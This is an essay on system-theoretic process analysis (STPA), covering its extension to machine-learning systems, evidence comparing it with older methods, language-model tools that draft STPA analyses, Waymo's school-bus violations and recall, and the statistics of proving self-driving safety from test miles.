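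The coarse layer explains a bad command, so standard STPA would put it in a loss scenario. The reward fits better in the control structure, since a developer uses it to direct training much as a controller directs a process. STAMP has always allowed such loops, as the analyses of Uber's management and the lander's development show. The survey therefore reveals more about how people use STPA than about the limits of the theory. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA but more costly and difficult. Both ratings are their own, and the greater comprehensiveness follows almost automatically from drawing a larger diagram.

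Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, apply the same idea to a complete driving system, a highway pilot that can ask the driver to take over. Its modules for perception, navigation and planning are separate, but developers train them together. The authors begin with only six hazards, such as not keeping a safe distance from other road users, and look for unsafe control actions in five stages of the system's life:

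| Stage | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Developers leave out the weaving traffic at highway ramps when they design training scenes |
| Data preparation | Map updates do not fully mark temporary speed limits at roadworks |
| Training | Training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles, such as debris |
| Verification | The validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense, fast traffic |
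| Deployment | The system does not prompt the driver to take over when it leaves the conditions it was designed for |

In the debris case, the causes include too few examples in the training data, poor labelling, and a network that detects small moving objects poorly. The resulting requirements are a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and a better network design. Kou and colleagues also add monitors that check the car's motion, perception and trajectory while it drives. When a monitor detects a problem, the car can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance or switch the function off, and developers use the record to improve training or testing.

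Analyzing all five stages together can reveal problems that separate analyses might miss. If the same team leaves dense traffic out of both the training scenes and the test library, the software will handle it poorly and the tests will not reveal the weakness. Kou and colleagues say that STPA of the running system alone would have missed most of their findings. This is plausible, but they did not have a second team try that narrower analysis. It is also hard to show that their requirements are sufficient. An engineer can check that a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of debris, but cannot conclude from this that the network will detect the next piece. Kou and colleagues leave formal verification to future work, and proofs about neural networks usually cover much narrower claims.

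### Steering when braking is not enough

A list of unsafe control actions does not show the order of events in an emergency, so Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine HARA and STPA with a finite state machine. A finite state machine lists the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They study a function that makes the car swerve, or even drift sideways, when a truck blocks the road at a T-junction.

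Under STPA, the function can be unsafe in four ways: it can fail to swerve, swerve when nothing is there, start too late, or swerve for too short or too long a time. The state machine has six states. The car goes from normal driving to a detected hazard and, if the risk is high, to an imminent collision. It then carries out the manoeuvre. Success returns it to normal driving, while failure leads to failed mitigation and then to a post-incident response, such as calling the emergency services. Six states would be few enough for model checking, but the state machine was used to organise simulations instead.

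They ran 1,880 of these, varying the car's speed, the time left before impact and the grip of the road. On a dry road, with 1,165 combinations of speed and time, steering avoided the collision in 81 per cent of cases and braking alone in 45 per cent. The mean impact speed fell from 18.9 to about 9 km/h. The crash was unavoidable but could still be made less severe in only 22 combinations (1.9 per cent). They explain that stopping and steering around the truck are about equally difficult at this junction, so the car usually either avoids the crash or hits hard. A team that tested only a few dozen combinations could easily have missed those 22.

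The advantage over braking may be smaller than the results suggest. The paper's formula implies that a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road can stop in time if it brakes at least 0.85 seconds or so before impact. Yet the simulated brakes prevented no collisions above roughly 56 km/h. Unless nearly all the faster runs allowed less time than that, the simulation made braking too weak. The percentages also give every combination equal weight, however rare it is on real roads, and the simulated car perceived its surroundings without error.

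Arab and colleagues report 100 per cent coverage of hazards and unsafe control actions, which they say their framework achieves "by construction". This figure means that every item on their list has a scenario attached to it. It can't show whether the list is missing a hazard. It also overstates how well the listed items were tested, because a truck blocked the road in every simulation, so none of them could test the danger of swerving when nothing is there.

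## Does STPA find more hazards than older methods?

In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis and other older methods found, plus many more, often involving software or no failure. They say that in some cases there had been an accident the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money. They support these claims with a footnote to talks at MIT's own workshops on the method.

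The claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find is much stronger than the claim that it finds more. A single scenario that a fault tree caught and STPA missed would refute the stronger claim. Checking it requires applying both methods to the same system and matching the two lists item by item.

### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them on master's courses, into three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Each group used all three methods, one for each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then two hours to use it. They did not know what the researchers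 expected to find.

Each group ended a session by agreeing on a list of software safety requirements. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements and sorted them into types, such as those dealing with a missing input or a wrong output. The averages were:

| Measure | Fault trees | Failure modes and effects analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
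| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both fault trees (p = 0.001) and failure modes and effects analysis (p = 0.021), and both differences were statistically significant. The extra time STPA took was also statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

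This is decent evidence that beginners write down more requirements with STPA, but the sample is small. The 21 participants worked in groups that each handed in one list per session, so the study compared only nine lists, three for each method.

It also can't show whether STPA found everything the other methods did. The three shares in the first row add up to exactly 100 per cent. If the researchers had merged duplicates, any requirement that two methods found would have counted towards both shares, and the total would have exceeded 100. So either no two methods found the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If no two methods found the same requirement, STPA missed everything the others found, which would contradict the handbook's claim. Separate counting is far more likely, but then the shares don't show how much the methods' findings overlapped.

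The second row looks worse for the handbook. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define this share relative to all the requirement types that the techniques together addressed. If they calculated it separately for each system, the older methods must have found some requirement types that STPA missed.

The results also don't support the claim that STPA is "much less costly". STPA took 22 minutes longer than failure modes and effects analysis but produced about a third more requirements, so it took slightly less time per requirement. Experienced analysts might be faster.

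### A blind test at a nuclear plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, used a different design in its study of high pressure coolant injection, an emergency system that pumps water into a reactor while the pressure inside is still high. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes it as a blind study of which of several methods could identify an accident when the analysts did not know what had happened. The handbook doesn't name the cases in which only STPA found an unknown accident, but this study is probably one of them.

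Blinding matters a great deal, because anyone who already knows how the Mars Polar Lander crashed can draw a control loop that contains the fault, and could probably draw a fault tree that contains it too. Finding an accident the analysts don't know about is also a better test than counting requirements, because the scenario is known to be possible and serious. But one accident tests each method only once. A method could find that scenario and miss ten others, and success may depend as much on the analyst as on the method.

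EPRI itself, however, concluded from its wider research on digital control systems in nuclear plants that no single existing method could deal with all their hazards. It suggested combining two established methods, which led to HAZCADS, a procedure that uses STPA and fault trees together. If STPA found everything, fault trees would add no new scenarios, but they would still help a plant decide which hazards to tackle first.

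### What a count leaves out

People who say that one method "finds more" hazards may mean that it lists more hazards, that it finds more of the hazards that matter, or that products designed with it hurt fewer people.

A list's length is its easiest property to measure and to inflate. An analyst who splits "brakes too late" into a wet-road case and a dry-road case doubles the count without learning much. Continental's list of 176 hazards appears heavily inflated, since many of them look like causes. The Stuttgart experiment measured length and variety but not the severity of the danger behind each requirement, so a list with one lethal flaw could score lower than a list of ten minor problems.

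None of these comparisons measured whether STPA reduced accidents in service. That would require years of operating data from many similar products, some designed with STPA and some without. Even then, the method's effect would be hard to isolate, because companies that adopt a new safety method are probably more careful in other ways too.

Who made the comparison also matters. Leveson created STPA, and she and Thomas teach it. In 2014 she led a comparison of STPA with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, who had built an STPA software tool called XSTAMPP, the comparison found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. Among outsiders, Teikari compared STPA with three older techniques in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, written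 for the Finnish research centre VTT in 2014, but that was a review with case examples, not an experiment.

None of this makes the favourable results wrong, but people who have spent years on a method are likely to be better at it than at its rivals, and a comparison they run will partly measure that skill. The evidence is consistent with STPA often catching problems the older methods miss, but it doesn't justify abandoning those methods.

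### Different analysts, different lists

If STPA's results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, two teams may find different hazards in the same system because they may think of different contexts for the same command.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes seminars and workshops on STPA attended by 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Thomas concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds can get consistent results, and that the staff used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. The evidence came mainly from participants' feedback and the facilitator's observations. A stronger test would have been to give several teams the same system and measure how closely their results agreed.

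The staff were less confident in the one section of the report that they wrote themselves. They said that an analysis depends on the competence of the people who do it, that they did not understand well what affects its quality, and that the agency had no criteria for judging an analyst's competence. These are serious gaps for a regulator, which has to decide whether to trust a company's analysis. The older methods may be no better, since a fault tree also contains only what its author thought of, as JPL's specialists found with the lander.

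### Thomas's structured scenarios

Practitioners had complained to Thomas that the search for unsafe control actions worked well but that writing loss scenarios felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds with a fixed procedure. It sorts the scenarios for each unsafe control action into four classes. For the lander's unsafe command, "shut down the engines while in the air", they are:

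| Where the problem lies | Scenario for the lander |
|---|---|
| Controller | The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the software shuts down the engines |
| Feedback | The lander is in the air, but the sensors do not show this properly |
| Path of the command | The software does not order a shutdown, but the engines receive the order |
| Controlled process | The engines receive no such order, but they stop |

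At this level, the four rows cover every case. If the software gave the order, its feedback was either adequate or inadequate, which gives the first two rows. If it didn't, the engines either received an order from elsewhere or stopped without one, which gives the other two.

The analyst looks for a remedy for each row before searching for detailed causes. For the first row, Thomas proposes that the software must prevent a shutdown unless there is an active landing signal. The real lander lacked this rule, and the row fits the probable failure, in which the software acted on a stored value after the sensors had gone back to showing no contact. An analyst who filled in that row in 1998 would have had to ask why software with correct readings would cut the engines, but Thomas already knew the answer when he chose the example.

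The analyst then fills in the causes, either by asking engineers who know the system, which took under 15 minutes for one scenario in a real project, or, more rigorously, by going through the parts of a generic controller, such as its responsibilities, its decision rules and the way it updates its process model. The four classes ensure that someone considers engines that stop by themselves, but they don't guarantee that anyone will think of a specific cause such as a frozen fuel line. Thomas's lists of common causes are open-ended, so they don't guarantee it either.

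He lists 14 trials from 2016 to 2024 on nuclear, space, aviation, car and software projects, with partners including General Motors, Japan's space agency and Google. He says that in every trial the procedure identified critical scenarios and causes that people had previously overlooked. He also reports that the results are more repeatable and depend less on who does the analysis. However, the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and he is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out.

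I rely more on the logic of the four classes than I would if the trials were better.

Thomas gives no counts and describes no control groups, and six of the 14 trials are MIT theses. People who review a design a second time will often find something new whatever method they use, so a fair trial would give another team the same number of hours with the ordinary procedure. Repeatability needs to be tested separately, by having separate teams apply the new procedure to the same system and comparing their scenarios.

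### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. Twenty commands can yield 80 unsafe control actions and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free, open-source software that uses a language model to do much of this work. An engineer supplies the losses, the hazards and a picture of the control structure. The model drafts the rest, and the engineer removes what is wrong.

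They tested it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the handbook's example of an aircraft braking system. Raters familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78 per cent) correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The score for loss scenarios was 49 out of 50. Earlier studies, which the paper summarises, had found at most about half of the output correct.

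The 98 per cent figure is hard to trust. The researchers had given the model all the sample hazards in the handbook's chapter, including some for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios addressed hazards from those other systems. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. The raters marked all 22 correct and useful. If those are not counted as useful, the score falls to 27 of 50, or 54 per cent. The handbook may also have been in the model's training data, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. Since the raters judged only what the model wrote, the scores don't show which dangers it missed.

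The model did better at identifying which hazards lead to which losses. Across 75 pairs from five systems, it found every link in the handbook, and its overall agreement with the handbook ranged from 75 per cent for radiation therapy to 100 per cent for the aircraft and car examples. It differed from the handbook only by adding links, and at least one of those was right, because the handbook had not connected needless radiation exposure of a non-patient with physical injury to a non-patient.

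*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) leaves fewer decisions to the model. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This stops the model from skipping a type of unsafe action, but the model still proposes the controllers and commands, so a control structure with few of them produces a short analysis.

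The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Given the same instructions for a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Claude's lists were four times as long but covered only about twice as many of the themes on the researchers' checklist. Repeat runs of a single model mostly gave similar totals. Software can therefore make one analyst more consistent, but different models still disagree, as different analysts do.

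Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself, because it can invent safety standards or lose track of which model wrote what. They checked whether the results reflected 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and eight for governing the tool, such as logging every call to the model. The results from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together reflected 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight governance principles. Those from GPT-4o and its smaller version reflected 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

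"Recovered" overstates the result, because the prompt already contained all 29 principles. The models weren't simply copying, since analyses of ordinary hardware with the same prompt almost never mentioned the eight governance principles. But the scoring was a keyword search, which favours long answers. When the researchers lengthened the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's governance score rose from three to eight. An early run had suggested that this score jumped when the prompt contained all the principles, but the result didn't replicate. In the controlled rerun, the weaker pair scored six with no principles in the prompt and three with all of them.

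Adding the 21 writing principles to the prompt did improve behaviour in a separate test of 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as made-up citations. The share of requests that the tool handled fully safely rose from 10 to 80 per cent. Practising safety engineers have not yet scored any of the analyses, so nobody knows how many of Claude's 183 unsafe control actions an expert would keep or what else they would add.

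## Waymo cars and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. During the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and some did so after Waymo had updated its software to prevent it. There are no reports of injuries. In Texas, where most of the known incidents happened, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped with its signals on must stop and stay stopped. That rule is short enough to write in temporal logic, and Waymo's cars seem to have broken it for at least two reasons.

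### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta pulled out of a side street and came upon a school bus letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing, and it had extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near the children, and drove away past the stop arm.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned from a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, and opened an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents as high, given how many miles Waymo's cars were covering.

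Austin had better evidence. Its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By October the cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing buses 12 times. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district wrote to Waymo on 29 October to ask it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines.

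Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars have a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The feature existed before the software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, cars began to register themselves as obstacles while waiting for a school bus.

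In STAMP's terms, the process model was false, because the bus was not trying to get past. The decision rule made things worse by ranking "get out of the way" above "stay stopped". The danger came from combining a sensible feature that makes room for buses with a change to Waymo's predictions, which the company presumably had good reasons to make. Waymo's remedy changed the ranking so that a car no longer puts clearing the road ahead of staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. As the recall report describes it, the remedy doesn't stop the software from wrongly registering the car as an obstacle, but that error should no longer make the car move.

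Waymo decided on 30 October to send out the change without waiting for its next regular release, and installed it on all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, after the repair was finished, it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

The district did not believe that Waymo's software updates had worked. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district called on Waymo to take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee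 that they would obey the law. Four days later the director of NHTSA's defects office asked by email whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), but Waymo kept its cars running.

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because some or all of the cars may not have had the new software yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that the 19 videos run from 19 August to 14 November and that the installation finished on 17 November. Later incidents are stronger evidence, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports one on 1 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's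 transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

### Which count is right

The published numbers look inconsistent mostly because they stop at different dates. Austin's total was 12 in October, 19 by 14 November, 20 by 5 December according to The Washington Times (2025), and 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) adds an incident on 25 March. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gave figures of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta in November 2026, when both were about a year old. The Atlanta figure matches Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025), from mid-December.

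Waymo's own figure is lower because it counts only the citations that Waymo had traced to the software fault. The recall report lists 12 of these, from 25 September to 14 November. If each of Austin's 19 violations led to a citation, Waymo had not traced at least seven of them to that fault. Hafezizadeh said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and some did not stop at all. The recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then moved off, so it does not cover a car that never slows down. There were therefore already signs in the autumn that the update might address only part of the problem.

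The updates probably helped, but the cars still did not stop every time, as the rule requires. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November and five in the next two months, or about 0.6 a week, though schools were closed for some of that time. The drop is consistent with Waymo's view that the updates had meaningfully improved performance, quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

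On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article based on the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

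That majority can't come from the public numbers, since 19 of Austin's 25 or so violations happened before the update. NHTSA presumably has other incidents from Waymo, and the filing marks both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The filing also lists eight citations from the Austin district, which may be for the violations since the update because the numbers roughly match, but this is a guess. The majority doesn't mean that the cars got worse, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about two months when the update was complete, while NHTSA may have been counting for most of a year afterward.

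Waymo replied that its cars "have received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim, and the incident of 25 March doesn't contradict it. The lack of citations is decent evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has a camera, although the period includes the summer holidays. It is weak evidence about cities without such cameras, because a violation has to be detected before anyone can fine the car's owner. The earliest event in Waymo's recall report, from 22 September, led to no citation, and Waymo found it by monitoring its own fleet.

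Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo accounts for a tiny share of both these passes and the cars on the road. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A proper comparison would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each of its cars in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December.

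### The question on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video.

A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the other direction, in the left through-lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.

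The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. Then the remote agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and so did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

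This doesn't look like the fault in the recall. A car with that fault would have moved off because its software had registered the car as blocking the bus. This car stopped, sent a query to a person, and moved after the person answered that there was no bus with active signals. If the cause was different, the November update could have worked perfectly and made no difference here.

The NTSB had not determined human error when School Bus Fleet (2026), a trade magazine, ran a headline on 5 March saying that it had. The NTSB's page calls the information preliminary and subject to change, and states that the agency is still determining the probable cause. The body of the magazine's article also describes the investigation as ongoing. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean January 2027 at the earliest. No later NTSB report on the incident seems to have appeared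 by early December 2026.

The finding could still include "human error", since the agent's answer was wrong. But the public account leaves out most of what an investigator would need to explain that answer, including the images the agent saw, how long the agent had to look at them, and how the car's software weighed the answer against its own sensor data.

### An illustrative STPA

The author wrote the short STPA below as an illustration, using only the public facts. It is not the work of Waymo or either federal agency.

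The loss is an injury to a child getting on or off a school bus. The hazard is a car passing a stopped school bus that has its signals on. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that a car must stay stopped until the red lights are off and the stop arm is folded away.

At the bottom of the control structure, the car's software commands the brakes, motor and steering, using feedback from its sensors. The diagram should also show the remote agent as a controller, and the agent's answers as control actions that can be unsafe. By the definition above, the agent only supplies information, which would make the agent a kind of sensor and leave the software in control. But on 12 January the agent's answer worked more like a command, because the car moved once it received the answer. Agents also sometimes do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica that same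 month, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Waymo writes the software and the prompts, trains the agents, and decides where and when the cars run. NHTSA can demand information from Waymo and press it to recall its cars. The school district's bus drivers operate the lights and stop arms, and its cameras record vehicles that ignore them, but the district has no authority over the cars and can only send letters and fines.

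| Controller | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car software | It moves the car past a stopped school bus while the stop arm is extended | The agent has answered "No", and the software accepts this even though the car's own cameras can see the arm |
| Remote agent | The agent answers "No" while the bus has its signals on | A passing car hides the stop arm in the agent's picture, and the picture catches the strobe lights between flashes |
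| Company | It keeps driverless cars running near school buses while its cars are still passing them illegally | Managers believe that an update has solved the problem, because it fixed the one fault their engineers had found |

The scenarios are possibilities, not findings. They are still enough to suggest constraints, starting with the wording of the question.

The question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is ambiguous, because "no" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that it is one with its signals off. An agent who saw no flashing lights in a poor picture could easily answer "no", which is dangerous because that answer lets the car go. The constraint should therefore be that the car may pass a bus only after a positive report that its signals are off. The prompt might be "Are the red lights off and the stop arm folded in?" An agent who couldn't see the signals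 would then answer "no", and the car would stay stopped. The agent would also need a separate button for "this is not a school bus", because otherwise the car might keep waiting for a yellow lorry, which has no stop arm.

The agent may have been looking at a misleading picture, which better wording would not fix. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the Waymo car's view. Strobe lights are dark for part of every cycle, and a still image could show them unlit. A suitable constraint is that the system must not accept an answer until the agent has seen several seconds of unobstructed video of the bus's lights and stop arm. If the agent on 12 January had already seen such video, this constraint would have changed nothing, and the problem lay elsewhere, perhaps in training or in the number of cars each agent handles.

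The remaining weak point is the car's reliance on the agent's answer. A constraint could forbid the car to pass a bus on an agent's word while its own sensors detect flashing lights or an extended arm. This is probably the most valuable of the three, because it would still work when the agent makes a mistake for a reason nobody foresaw.

It is also the hardest to write down exactly. The car presumably asked because its software was unsure, so someone has to decide how sure the software must be of a stop arm before an agent can no longer overrule it. If that threshold is too low, cars will get stuck behind parked buses, and remote agents exist partly to free stuck cars. Requiring near-certainty could allow a repeat of what happened on 12 January. Waymo could ask a second agent whenever the car detects a possible signal, but two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake.

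### Stopping the cars

The company's row in the table needs a different kind of constraint. When Waymo's cars keep breaking a safety rule, the company must keep them out of the situation where they break it until it has explained every violation, including those that don't match the fault it has already found. The district's demand was one way to do this, but it meant losing about eight hours of service each school day. Koopman mentions others, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking software to route around the buses.

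Waymo later took a similar step when it restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the causes of a problem involving construction zones, according to its recall report (Waymo, 2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June 2026 and started returning them to freeways nine days later.

If Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, taking them off the road for eight hours a day puts their passengers into more dangerous cars and could injure more people than it protects. A reader made roughly this point in a comment on Koopman's article. It is a fairly good argument against the district's demand that Waymo stand down. It is a much weaker argument against routing around stopped buses, which would delay passengers by a few minutes, and it gives no reason to leave the prompt as it was.

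Neither the district nor NHTSA could make that choice quickly. The district had video of the violations but no power to stop the cars, and NHTSA, which had more power, needed time to gather facts. On 3 December it asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around school buses, what criteria let a car pass one, and how the company designed changes to the agents' interface. NHTSA asked these questions, which were the right ones, 40 days before the agent in Novi answered "No", but a request for information doesn't change how a car behaves at a bus stop. Koopman suggests that states treat a company's software like a licensed driver, which would collect points for violations and have to stop driving after too many. The video from Austin's buses would then go to someone with the power to take the cars off the road.

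## What millions of test miles can show

A company whose cars have driven many miles without killing anyone has learned something about how often they will kill people in the future, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Three divided by the miles

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death in every mile, and that the miles are independent, so that what happens in one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

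e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 3/*n*. If the rate were higher than that, a clean record over *n* miles would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles.

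Driving those distances would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars were 20 per cent better, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it, or 215 billion miles if they were 5 per cent better. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before putting their cars on sale, developers could not prove by test-driving alone that the cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

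Large improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones. A fleet that cut deaths by 80 per cent would have almost a nine-in-ten chance of demonstrating some improvement within about 580 million miles. Injury rates also take fewer miles to test than death rates, because injuries are much more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches that rate with only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

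### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
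| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running driverless cars. They include crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car. The human figures come from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of this comparison at 56.7 million miles.

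The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by all drivers' total mileage would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them under "serious injury or worse", where its percentages imply three crashes, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if none of the three was fatal, 3/*n* would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the national human rate in the RAND calculation. That rate has since risen, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for a city taxi. The large drop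 in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but there aren't yet enough miles to establish one.

### Does the result hold up?

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes, then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's figure.

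Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because, according to Collision Repair Mag, it covers only about 555,000 miles, in which human drivers would have had about two crashes at the average rate for the four cities.

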